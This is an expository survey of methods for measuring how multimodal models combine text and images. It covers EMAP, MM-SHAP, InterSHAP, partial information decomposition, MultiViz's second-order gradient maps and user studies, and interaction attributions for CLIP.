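As a first check, Hessel and Lee generated pairs of random vectors and labelled each pair by the sign of its dot product, which depends on multiplying the entries of one vector by those of the other. They used random matrices to turn the vectors into a "text" of 1,000 numbers and an "image" of 2,000. A linear model, which can only add the contributions of the text and the image, classified 52.8% of the test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. A neural network got 99.0%, and its EMAP got 53.8%.

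They also tested LXMERT on VQA 2.0 and on GQA, a similar dataset. The designers of both had balanced the data so that models that ignore one input would score poorly. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, so LXMERT does combine the question with the photograph on these tasks. The additive remainder still scores higher than a model that always gives the most common answer (23.4% and 18.1%), and does about as well as older networks that receive only the question (44.3% and 41.1%).

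### Seven tasks from social media

The main experiments use posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit that nobody had balanced in this way. Some of the researchers who collected them had stressed how text and image create meaning together. For each task, Hessel and Lee trained several models that can represent interactions between text and image, including LXMERT and a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, and applied EMAP to the best one. The table gives AUC for the Instagram tasks and the smaller sentiment task, an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) for the image-text relation on Twitter, and accuracy for the other tasks, all out of 100.

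| Task | Image only | Text only | Linear model on both | Best interactive model | Its EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: author's intent | 73.6 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: how the meanings relate | 56.5 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: literal overlap | 61.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: does the image show the text or add to it? | 47.2 | 37.6 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
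| Reddit: which post is more popular? | 59.1 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, 603 posts | 73.3 | 69.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 4,000 posts | 67.2 | 73.1 | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

In six of the seven tasks, removing the interactions lowered performance by at most 0.2 points. Comparing a model with a linear one can give a misleading picture of how much it gains from combining text and image. On the larger sentiment task, the support vector machine beat the linear model by 4.8 points, and its EMAP kept all but 0.2 of them. A polynomial kernel also multiplies features within the text and within the image, and most of the gain must have come from those products.

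The models did compute some interactions, but these hardly helped. On the intent task, EMAP changed 4.4% of the predicted labels, while retraining with a different random seed changed only 0.1%. Among the changed cases where either the model or its EMAP was right, the model was right 51.2% of the time, so the interactions corrected a label about as often as they made it wrong.

The exception is the task of judging whether a tweet's image shows what the text mentions and whether the image adds meaning, where the loss is 2.4 points. In one tweet that only the original model classified correctly, the caption mentions a dog's eyebrows, which would be hard to find in the photograph without the caption. Even on this task, a model given only the image reaches 47.2 of the 53.4 points.

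### Convincing heatmaps from a sum

Saliency maps can't reveal that a classifier only adds a score for the text to a score for the image. Suppose the cheerfulness classifier works this way and receives the beach photograph with "Lovely sunshine". Grad-CAM might colour the sun in the photograph, and a map of the text might colour the word "sunshine". Grad-CAM would produce the same map of the photograph if the text were "Pouring with rain", but side by side the two maps look as if the classifier had connected the word with the sun.

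Both maps may be faithful, because the sun and the word did raise the score. But two sensible heatmaps don't show that the network combined the image and the text. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* that popular saliency maps capture only first-order attributions.

A network's design doesn't prove that it reasons jointly either. LXMERT has cross-attention layers and uses them to combine its inputs on VQA 2.0. On the Reddit task and the smaller sentiment task, the best model was a version of LXMERT, but its additive approximation did just as well.

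### Odd pairs, particular posts and threshold effects

With 500 posts, 249,500 of the 250,000 cells in EMAP's table pair a text with an image from a different post, and the classifier may behave strangely on these artificial pairs. EMAP still needs them, because if only the real posts counted, an additive model could match any classifier by giving each text the score of its own post and every image a score of zero.

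The result also depends on which posts are used. If both posts in the example had the text "Lovely sunshine", the rows for the second classifier would be (1, −1) and (1, −1), and EMAP would reproduce them exactly. The classifier would then appear additive, even though it only compares text with image. On a large data set, EMAP takes so much computation that researchers have to run it on a sample. For the Reddit task, Hessel and Lee used random subsets of about 500 posts.

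A model can use interactions between text and image without any effect on its accuracy. In a small example, Hessel and Lee give three posts with scores of −1.3, 3 and 0.7, for which EMAP yields −0.8, 2.1 and 0.5. Removing the interactions changes every score but no sign, so the labels stay the same. Because a label depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls, an additive model can also imitate the rule "positive only if both features are present" by giving each feature 1 point and setting the threshold at 1.5. With one yes-or-no feature per input, additive models can imitate 14 of the 16 possible rules, all except "exactly one feature is present" and its opposite. With three features per input, Hessel and Lee tried more than five million random rules, and no additive model fitted any of them perfectly.

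This makes it unlikely that most interesting tasks are additive. EMAP tests one trained model on one data set, and a better model might learn interactions that this one missed. Hessel and Lee suggest that interactions may take more training data to learn (the Instagram tasks have only 1,300 posts), or that the models processed each input too poorly to benefit from combining them. They recommend that researchers report the EMAP of their best model alongside text-only, image-only and additive models. EMAP can also identify the posts whose predicted label it changes, but it doesn't show where in a post the interaction lies. *MultiViz* (2022) tries to locate it with second derivatives.

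### MM-SHAP: how much of the answer came from the text?

Two later scores replace accuracy with Shapley values. The first, *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022), measures each modality's share of the total contribution to a model's prediction. Parcalabescu and Frank object to accuracy because it can stay the same when a modality the model uses is removed. For example, a good model that checks whether captions fit photographs answers "no match" when a photograph of a dog has a caption about a cat. If the researcher deletes the photograph, the model still answers "no match", and a researcher relying on accuracy would wrongly conclude that the photograph was irrelevant.

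MM-SHAP estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every word token and every image patch by masking random selections of them. It then adds up the absolute values within each modality. The text's share is

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}, \qquad \Phi_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|$$

and the image's share is the remainder.

Models differed in which modality they relied on more. For COCO photographs with their correct captions, the text's share was 35.5% in LXMERT, 50.3% in CLIP and 63.4% in a version of ALBEF trained to find images that match a caption. The share also depended on the input. LXMERT's rose to 62.8% when the captions were mismatched, and was 51.5% on VQA 2.0.

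A balanced MM-SHAP share is not evidence that a model combines text and image. In the running example, $p + q + pq$ and the additive score $2p + 1.5q$ have the same Shapley values, so both get shares of 40% and 60%. CLIP's balanced shares may result partly from the method. CLIP encodes the image and the text separately and multiplies the results to get a similarity score, and Shapley values split a product of two inputs equally when the baseline for both is zero.

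Adding up absolute values also makes the text's and image's shares depend on how the program divides the inputs. Two words that contribute +3 and −3 cancel out in the score but add 6 to the text's total. Cutting the image into more patches can separate positive from negative evidence and increase the image's total. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by keeping the number of patches similar to the number of words, but they don't eliminate it.

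### InterSHAP: how much came from the combination?

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treat each modality as a single part and measure the interaction's share. Call the outputs with neither input, the first only, the second only and both $v_0$, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_{12}$. For two inputs, their definition comes down to

$$\text{InterSHAP} = \frac{|\Delta|}{|v_1 - v_0| + |v_2 - v_0| + |\Delta|}, \qquad \Delta = v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 + v_0$$

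It is 2/(1 + 2 + 2), or 40%, for $p + q + pq$, and 0 for any additive score. For a whole data set, the method averages each term over the examples before taking absolute values, so interactions in opposite directions can cancel.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data. When the label depended only on whether a hidden feature in one input differed from a hidden feature in the other, a trained network had an InterSHAP of 98.0%. When one input held all the information, InterSHAP was 0.2%. On random data, where there was nothing to learn, InterSHAP was still 57.8%, but applying EMAP changed the network's F1 score by only 0.6 points. The two results differ because InterSHAP measures whether a network combines its inputs, while EMAP tests whether combining them improves its predictions.

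The shares were small on medical data. They ranged from 0.4% to 1.9% for networks that identify the type of a blood-forming cell from its RNA and proteins, and from 1.2% to 12.3% for networks that predict diagnoses or deaths from the records of intensive care patients. Under EMAP, the cell networks lost no performance and the hospital networks lost at most about one point.

Even these small percentages may overstate the interactions, because Wenderoth and colleagues apply InterSHAP to probabilities. For example, if a network only adds branch scores of 1 and 2, converting the results to probabilities with the logistic function gives an InterSHAP of about 21%, higher than in any of the medical networks.

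The distortion is larger for rare classes. Wenderoth and colleagues found that predictions of the two rarest cell types depended largely on interactions. For one of them, B-cell progenitors, the average probability was 0.7%. If the score for such a class starts at −5, which corresponds to that probability, and each input adds 2.5, the probabilities are 0.7% with neither input, 7.6% with either one and 50% with both. InterSHAP is then 72%, although the score is a plain sum. The finding about rare cells may therefore reflect the shape of the logistic curve more than how the network uses RNA and proteins.

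*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) avoids the problem by using the raw risk score. It concludes that its models, which combine tissue images with RNA data, mostly add the contributions of the two inputs. But its percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Wenderoth and colleagues. In its worked example, the four scores are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.05, so the interaction is 0.05. This is 4.8% of the total by the formula above. The paper counts only half of the interaction and reports 2.4%.

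Training a network to use interactions doesn't necessarily make it use them much more. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a training objective for this purpose. The objective raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a data set for recognising humour, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital records. By this measure, more than 90% of each network's behaviour still comes from the separate inputs.

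### Does the 2020 picture still hold?

Nobody seems to have published an EMAP test of current multimodal language models, so there is no direct update for social media posts. For questions about images, newer measurements support the 2020 result that models can combine their inputs. These measurements also show large differences between models and tasks.

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) examined 26 open models with up to 90 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used partial information decomposition, which divides the information that the inputs give about a model's answer into four parts. Redundant information is available from either input, one unique part is available only from the image, another is available only from the text, and synergy appears only when both inputs are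 present. In *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, Liang (2024) illustrates synergy with sarcasm that a listener recognises because the words clash with the tone of voice.

Synergy made up a larger share on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which asks about objects that may not be in the picture. Its share was smaller on a set of medical questions and on Reefknot, which also tests for invented content, and there models relied more on the text. On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were more accurate (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74) and lost more accuracy when the image was removed (0.81 and 0.74). Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 models relied more on synergy, and Gemma 3 models relied more on the text.

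High synergy doesn't prove that a model is non-additive. Suppose an output is the sum of two fair coins, each worth 0 or 1. Either coin alone provides 0.5 bits of information about the sum, and both together provide 1.5 bits. At least 0.5 bits must therefore count as synergy, even though the output is additive. The estimates also require replacing one input's internal representation with random noise, which can't be done in closed commercial models because their internals aren't accessible.

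*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly the same patterns in 20 image-text models. After ordinary fine-tuning, synergy made up 67.5% of the information for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of image questions. In absolute terms it was 1.20, compared with 0.20 for Gemma3-12B.

Fang and colleagues' results for video and sound look more like those for the social media posts. They tested three models on questions about music videos that were meant to need both. Synergy between video and sound made up only 10% to 13% of the information the two provided, and most of the rest came from the video alone. They see this as a bottleneck in the models. The questions may also be part of the reason, because removing the sound lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 points. On questions about the sound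 itself, removing it lowered accuracy by 13 to 26 points, so the models were able to use it.

Models that write their answers also tend to rely heavily on the text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) applied MM-SHAP to four such models with 7 billion parameters each, and the text contributed more than the image in every task. Some of this is unavoidable, because the text includes the instructions for what to do with the image. The image's share was larger when the models explained their answers than when they gave them.

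The closest recent study of posts, *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026), tested eight open models on memes. The models had to detect irony, metaphor and other figurative meaning from the whole meme, from its text alone, or from its image with the text painted over. Performance usually dropped when either part was missing. For irony and sarcasm the models depended mainly on the image, while for metaphor they needed both parts, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a complex interplay. These results don't show that the models combine the two parts, because the cheerfulness classifier would also do worse without the text or the photograph, even though it only adds their contributions. To find out whether the models combine the parts of a meme, researchers would have to pair its text with images from other memes, as EMAP does.

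## MultiViz: interaction maps tested on people

MultiViz, a toolkit from 2022, maps which words a model connects with which parts of an image. EMAP measures how much a classifier gains from combining the text with the image, but doesn't show these connections. The MultiViz paper also reports a test of whether people who saw the maps understood the model better, which is uncommon in this field.

### Four stages

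MultiViz splits an explanation into four stages. For a question about a photograph, they are:

| Stage | What the user sees | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of each input | Words and image regions that affect the answer | Gradients, LIME or Shapley values |
| Interactions between inputs | Image regions that go with a chosen word | EMAP, DIME or second-order gradients |
| Inner features | What single units in the last hidden layer respond to | Maps for this example, and other examples that activate the unit strongly |
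| Final prediction | Units that matter most for the answer | A sparse linear model |

DIME applies EMAP's split to a single example and makes separate maps for the additive part and the interaction. MultiViz explains inner features with the same methods as its first two stages, but applies them to the activation of one unit instead of the answer's score. It also retrieves the dataset examples that activate the unit most. If they all show clothes, the unit is probably related to clothes.

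The last stage approximates the prediction $y$ as a weighted sum of the unit activations, which form the matrix $M$ with one row for each of $N$ examples. It chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert M\beta - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert\beta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term penalises errors. The second pushes many weights to exactly zero, so only a few units remain, and the third keeps the weights small. The interface shows the five units with the highest weights.

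### Differentiating twice

The developers' own contribution to the interaction stage is the second-order gradient. Any score that depends on a text $t$ and an image $v$ can take the form

$$f(t, v) = g(t) + h(v) + r(t, v)$$

where $r$ is the interaction. The user picks a word, and the program differentiates the score with respect to it. This removes $h$, which doesn't depend on the text. The program then differentiates the result with respect to the image, which removes what is left of $g$:

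$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial t\,\partial v} = \frac{\partial^2 r}{\partial t\,\partial v}$$

Suppose the question is whether a soup is creamy, and the score is $f = 2w + s + 3c + 4ws$, where $w$ stands for the word "creamy", $s$ for the soup region and $c$ for a piece of carrot. All three equal 1. An ordinary gradient map gives the soup 5 and the carrot 3, so it highlights both. The second-order map shows how the slope for the word, $2 + 4s$, changes with each image region. It gives the soup 4 and the carrot 0, because the carrot raises the score by the same amount whether or not the question contains "creamy".

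The method needs only two backward passes. The first gives the slope for the word, and the second gives the change in that slope for every pixel at once. A real word enters the network as a list of numbers, so the program has to combine the slopes for those numbers into one number before the second pass.

The map still describes only tiny changes around one example. *MultiViz* defines an interaction by averaging the squared second derivative over all inputs and checking whether the average is above zero. A map at one point can miss an interaction that exists elsewhere. For example, the second derivative of $w^2s$ is $2w$, which is zero at $w = 0$. The map's values also aren't contributions to the score. In the running example $p + q + pq$, the second derivative is 1, although the interaction contributes 2 points. Slightly changing the numbers that represent a word usually produces numbers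 that don't represent any word.

### When every second derivative is zero

A more serious problem is that ReLU networks have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, even when their inputs interact. For example, $f = \text{ReLU}(w + s - 1)$ is 1 if both the word and the soup are present and 0 otherwise, so the score comes entirely from their interaction. But the function's slope changes only along the line $w + s = 1$, so the second-order map is blank when both are present.

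*Explaining Explanations* (2020) had already pointed out that earlier second-order methods fail to detect any interaction in ReLU networks. *Computing Second Order Gradients*, a tutorial for the saliency library Zennit, demonstrates this with a few lines of code that return only zeros.

*MultiViz* doesn't discuss ReLUs, and may therefore have misread one result. For a network that makes predictions from intensive care records in the MIMIC database, the second-order gradients were all zero, and *MultiViz* concluded that the interaction between the inputs was negligible. The network came from *MultiBench* (2021), a collection of multimodal datasets and models, and its layers after the fusion use LeakyReLU. This variant multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so it is also made of straight pieces. Near any example, such layers add up weighted features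 of the two inputs, so the mixed derivative is zero whatever the branches compute and however much the network relies on interactions.

The conclusion may be nearly right. When Wenderoth and colleagues applied EMAP to networks for intensive care records, performance dropped by at most about one point. But that evidence comes from comparing outputs, which works with ReLUs, and the zeros don't strengthen it.

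Most of the other networks in the toolkit are less affected. The transformers multiply inputs in their attention layers, and the network for film posters and plot summaries multiplies poster features by summary features directly. These products have a mixed derivative even if there are ReLUs around them.

The usual repair replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

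$$\text{SoftPlus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the curve comes to the ReLU. In the example, $\beta = 1$ gives a second derivative of 0.20, but the score becomes 1.31 instead of 1. With $\beta = 10$, the score is almost exactly 1, but the second derivative drops to 0.0005. So a map computed at a single point either explains a noticeably different network or barely shows the interaction. *Explaining Explanations* avoids this by adding up second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, much as integrated gradients do with first derivatives. The path crosses the bend, so the method can detect it.

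*SmoothHess* (2023) keeps the ReLUs and smooths the network's output by adding random noise to the input. It measures how the first derivatives vary with the noise, because nearly all the second derivatives are zero and averaging them over the noisy copies would be useless. If the slope for the word tends to be higher when the noise strengthens the soup region, the two interact. *H-Sets* (2026), which searches for groups of interacting pixels in image classifiers, still has to replace the ReLU with a smooth function. *MultiSHAP* (2025) avoids second derivatives by using Shapley values to map interactions between words and image regions.

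### Can people predict the model?

The developers' first user study tested whether people could predict a model's output from its explanations. It used three tasks: answering questions about photographs (VQA 2.0), identifying film genres from posters and plot summaries (MM-IMDb), and judging the sentiment of people speaking in videos (CMU-MOSEI). For each task, 15 participants worked in five groups of three. The first group saw only the importance of each input. Each later group saw everything the previous group saw plus one addition: first the interactions, then maps for the most important inner features, then other examples that activate those features, and finally the weights of the final prediction.

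On VQA 2.0, the group with the full tool was the most accurate, and its members agreed most with each other. *MultiViz* reports that every added stage improved both accuracy and agreement on the other two tasks. Participants could predict both the model's mistakes and its correct answers.

In interviews, participants singled out the inner features, and especially the other examples, as helpful. The group that had everything except the prediction weights found the feature views more useful than the importance and interaction maps in 61.7% of cases. With the full tool, the figure was 80.0%. The interaction maps did help with the film posters, which surprised the developers because they hadn't expected that task to depend much on interactions.

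With three people per group, one unusually good or careless participant can shift a result considerably. No group worked without explanations, so the study can't show how much better the participants did than someone who saw only the photograph and the question. The order of the stages also matters, because each stage gets credit for what it adds to the previous ones. The prediction weights might have added little if people had seen them first.

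The explanations may also have revealed the answers. If the retrieved examples are all questions about blue objects, a participant could reasonably guess "blue" without understanding how the model works. The VQA participants saw interaction maps from DIME, so their success is not evidence about second-order gradients.

### Naming features and sorting errors

In the second study, 15 people with similar backgrounds, split into three groups of five, each described what 12 inner features of a VQA model stood for. One group saw maps for a single example, another also saw other examples without highlighting, and the third saw those examples with the important parts highlighted. The developers sorted the 180 descriptions by hand into 29 concepts, counting "t-shirts" and "things to wear", for instance, as the same concept.

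Agreement and confidence were highest in the third group, where all five people chose the same concept for 7 of the 12 features. That is a lot of agreement with 29 concepts to choose from, though the hand sorting may have helped. People can also agree on a wrong label. Five people who see the same pictures of clothes will probably all write "clothes", even if the unit responds to a kind of fabric pattern. A stricter test would have asked them to use their label to predict which new examples activate the unit.

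The third study did include a control group. Ten people sorted the errors of models for VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Five had MultiViz and could request second-order gradients for any words. The other five had only the example, the model's answer and the correct answer. For each error, participants decided whether the model had failed to recognise something in one input, failed to connect the inputs, or failed to draw the right conclusion from them. In one case, the model had linked the word "creamy" to a piece of carrot. In another, it had connected "chair" with the right object but still gave the wrong answer.

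People with MultiViz sorted the errors more consistently than people without it. For LXMERT, the VQA model, they attributed an average of 8.8 of 23 errors to recognition, 6.8 to the connection between inputs and 7.4 to the final step. Nobody knew the true causes, though, and the three categories match the way MultiViz organises its explanations, so people may have agreed only because they were looking at the same screen.

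### The blue bug

The last case is the most convincing because it led to a fault that anyone can verify. The developers selected the five inner features of LXMERT that were most active when it made errors. Users found that two of these consistently related to questions about colour. LXMERT was right in only 5.5% of cases where the correct answer or its own answer was "blue", and these failures made up 8.8% of its errors. The developers then searched the code and found that a widely used version of LXMERT, distributed by Hugging Face, swapped the red and blue values of every pixel before the image reached the network.

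The tool identified the right concept but arguably the wrong stage. *MultiViz* counts it as a success that the maps placed the problem in the final prediction rather than in image recognition, but the fault was in the image processing, before the prediction. The model could still find the right object and connect it with the question. The maps looked fine because they show where a model gets its evidence, not what colour it receives there.

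A simple list of the model's accuracy for each answer would also have revealed the problem with "blue". The feature views may still have saved time, but nobody compared the two approaches. The MultiViz code uses the faulty version of LXMERT by default, so participants in the earlier VQA studies were probably trying to understand a model that treated red as blue.

### Do practitioners gain anything?

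All the participants had or were working towards a graduate degree in science or engineering, and they knew about machine learning. The developers trained them with a video before each session. Doctors or content moderators might find five hidden units and their weights much less helpful. A 2018 study, which *MultiViz* cites, found that explanations did not make VQA models more predictable to people.

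Newer studies have mixed results. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) supports the optimistic view. It presents a model that marks the evidence for its answer on a scanned document. Participants could often work out the answer from the marks alone, and they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. However, the tool's developers again ran the test themselves, and a box drawn around the answer makes the first task fairly easy.

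Other studies suggest that explanations raise confidence more reliably than understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The model worked with text alone, so the result may not carry over to maps of images, but it does show why ratings are a poor substitute for a prediction test. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss and Schmitt (2026) had multimodal language models write explanations of saliency maps and similar graphics. Their 128 participants rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales, but these ratings don't measure whether they understood the graphics better.

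For practitioners, the format of an explanation seems to matter. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 healthcare workers AI advice on chest X-rays. Written explanations made them rely too much on the advice, and adding saliency maps reduced this. Heatmaps were more useful here than in the neurosurgeon study, where they made no significant difference to accuracy. How much the explanations helped also depended on whether they were factually correct and whether their quality matched that of the advice.

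In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), explanations mainly made people more decisive. Participants judged answers by the image-text model LLaVA in three stages. In one version of the study, they were unsure about 65.3% of cases after the first stage and only 5.0% after the last. The accuracy of the judgements they did make fell from 67.3% to 63.5%. As a share of all cases, correct judgements therefore rose from about 23% to 60%, and wrong ones from about 11% to 35%.

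## CLIP: which words match which parts of the image

CLIP is a model that scores how well a text fits an image. OpenAI trained it on captioned images from the web and released it in 2021. People use it to search photo collections and to sort images into categories, and it often serves as the visual part of larger image-text models. The formula for its score is simple enough that a saliency method can compute the interaction between every word and every image patch. This requires only first derivatives, whereas MultiViz gets its interaction maps from second derivatives, which are zero in many networks.

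### One dot product

CLIP is a dual encoder. An image encoder turns the image $a$ into a list of numbers $g(a)$, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns the text $b$ into a list $h(b)$ of the same length. Neither encoder receives anything from the other. The score is the dot product of the two lists:

$$f(a, b) = g(a)^{\top} h(b) = \sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b)$$

CLIP scales the image and text embeddings to length 1 before taking their dot product, so the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Training raised the scores of images paired with their own captions and lowered the scores of mismatched pairs. Because the two encoders are separate, a search engine can store the embeddings of a million photographs and compare each new query with all of them without running the image encoder again.

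Every term of the sum multiplies an image number by a text number. The score $p + q + pq$ from the running example also has terms that depend on one input alone, but a dot product has only terms like $pq$. (If one of the text numbers is the same for every text, though, its term depends only on the image. This becomes important below.)

### Identical heatmaps, opposite pairings

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and the caption mentions both. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the features of the dog and the ball in the photograph, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the features of the words "dog" and "ball". All four equal 1. Compare two models:

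$$f_1 = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2, \qquad f_2 = a_1b_2 + a_2b_1$$

The model $f_1$ matches the dog with "dog" and the ball with "ball", while $f_2$ matches the dog with "ball" and the ball with "dog". Both give a score of 2. Every slope is 1 in both models (for $a_1$, it is $b_1$ in $f_1$ and $b_2$ in $f_2$), so gradient times input gives every feature a 1. With 0 as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give every feature ½ in both models.

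Removing a whole input doesn't help either. The scores with neither input, the image only, the text only and both are 0, 0, 0 and 2 for both models, so each has an interaction of 2. The models differ only in their mixed second derivatives, which score the pairs:

| | "dog" in $f_1$ | "ball" in $f_1$ | "dog" in $f_2$ | "ball" in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the photograph | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
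| Ball in the photograph | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### From one score to a table of pairs

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive such a table for any differentiable dual encoder. They choose a black image $r_a$ and a text of empty padding tokens $r_b$ as baselines, and start from the familiar comparison of four scores:

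$$\Delta = f(a, b) - f(r_a, b) - f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)$$

The difference between two values of a function is the integral of its slope. Using this once for the image and once for the text gives

$$\Delta = \int_{r_b}^{b}\int_{r_a}^{a} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 f(x, y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

where $i$ runs over the image features and $j$ over the text features. For a dot product, the mixed derivative is

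$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}$$

The image slopes don't depend on the text, and the text slopes don't depend on the image. The double integral therefore splits into products of two single integrals. As in integrated gradients, Moeller and colleagues follow a straight line from the baseline to the input and average the slopes along it:

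$$J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The text gets a matrix $J^b$ in the same way. A matrix of slopes is a Jacobian, so they call these integrated Jacobians. The score for a pair of features is then

$$A_{ij} = (a_i - r_{a,i})\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b_j - r_{b,j})$$

and all the cells of the table add up to $\Delta$.

For a dot product, $\Delta$ equals $(g(a) - g(r_a))^{\top}(h(b) - h(r_b))$, the change in the image embedding times the change in the text embedding. The method divides each change among the parts of the input that caused it, which gives every patch and every word a list of numbers. Each cell is the dot product of one patch's list and one word's list.

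For example, let the embeddings have two numbers. The dog patch contributes (2, 0) to the image embedding and the ball patch (0, 1). The word "dog" contributes (1, −1) to the text embedding and "ball" (0, 2). The table is then:

| | "dog" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 2 | 0 |
| Ball patch | −1 | 2 |

The cells sum to 3, as they should, since the changes in the embeddings are (2, 1) and (1, 1).

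The final formula uses only first derivatives, so ReLUs don't fill the table with zeros. The split requires separate encoders, though, because in a model with cross-attention, such as LXMERT, the image slopes would depend on the text.

In practice, each token is a list of features, and the program adds up the cells that belong to the same patch and word. With 14 by 14 patches and a caption of 20 tokens, this leaves 3,920 cells. The same table lets a user select a phrase and see its scores on the image, or select a region and see its scores on the caption.

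### Where the exactness ends

The cells add up to $\Delta$, not to CLIP's score. The two are approximately equal only if all three scores with a baseline are close to zero, which Moeller and colleagues assume. Suppose a photograph and its caption score 0.30, but CLIP gives 0.20 if the image is black, the caption is blank, or both. Then $\Delta$ is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.10, so the cells add up to only a third of the score.

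The program also approximates each integral with a sum over 50 steps, which introduces an error that shrinks as the number of steps grows. A harder problem is that a correct total doesn't guarantee correct cells, because a different path from the baseline to the input could distribute the same total differently.

The locations are also approximate. To save computation, Moeller and colleagues trace the score back only to the second-to-last layer of each encoder, not all the way to pixels and words. By that layer, attention has mixed the tokens several times, so a high score for "dog" at one patch may depend on information from elsewhere in the photograph.

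### Does "dog" point to the dog?

Moeller and colleagues tested the table on about 3,500 captioned photographs from COCO. They selected a word for an object that appears once in the photograph, and checked whether the patch with the highest score for that word lay inside the hand-drawn box around the object. They also removed patches from the image in order of their scores, left the caption whole, and measured the area under the curve of CLIP's score. In a second version, they inserted patches instead. These are the results for OpenAI's model with 14 by 14 patches:

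| Method | Highest patch in the box | Removing patches (lower is better) | Inserting patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues | 79.0% | 16.33 | 24.43 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 21.04 | 20.47 |
| Direct products, second-last layer | 38.1% | 20.91 | 20.60 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 20.25 | 20.58 |
| Direct products, final layer | 21.4% | 23.97 | 16.24 |
| Random order | – | 20.47 | 20.47 |

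Interaction-CAM extends Grad-CAM to patch-word pairs. Moeller and colleagues show that it is a special case of their method, with zeros as baselines and one step instead of 50. It uses only the gradients at the input, so it misses any feature whose effect has levelled off there. The direct products multiply each patch's embedding by each word's embedding, without using gradients. InteractionLIME hides random patches and words, then fits a simple model with one term per pair to the resulting scores.

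The Interaction-CAM row shows that pointing tests can be misleading. The method's maps pointed to the right object more than half the time, but removing the patches they ranked highest did slightly less damage than removing patches at random.

Results also varied between versions of CLIP. An open version trained on LAION, a different collection of web images, pointed to the right object in 63.3% of cases. After more training on COCO captions, this rose to 83.2%, although that training included no object locations. Before the extra training, an average of 92% of the positive scores fell inside the box for sheep, compared with 7% for snowboards. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP can link a kind of object with its name only if that kind appeared in its training data. That is plausible, but the extra training might also have made the deep tokens more local, which would improve the maps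 without improving the match between words and objects.

### Negative scores and tennis courts

The table can contain negative scores, which most heatmaps leave out. Moeller and colleagues used photographs of two different objects, both named in the caption. The score between a word and the object it names was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. They interpret this as a sign that CLIP penalises mismatches rather than just ignoring them.

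The sign of a cell depends on the baseline. A negative score between "ball" and the dog means that the dog patch moves the image embedding away from "ball" compared with a black image. With an average photograph as the baseline, the same patch might have a positive score.

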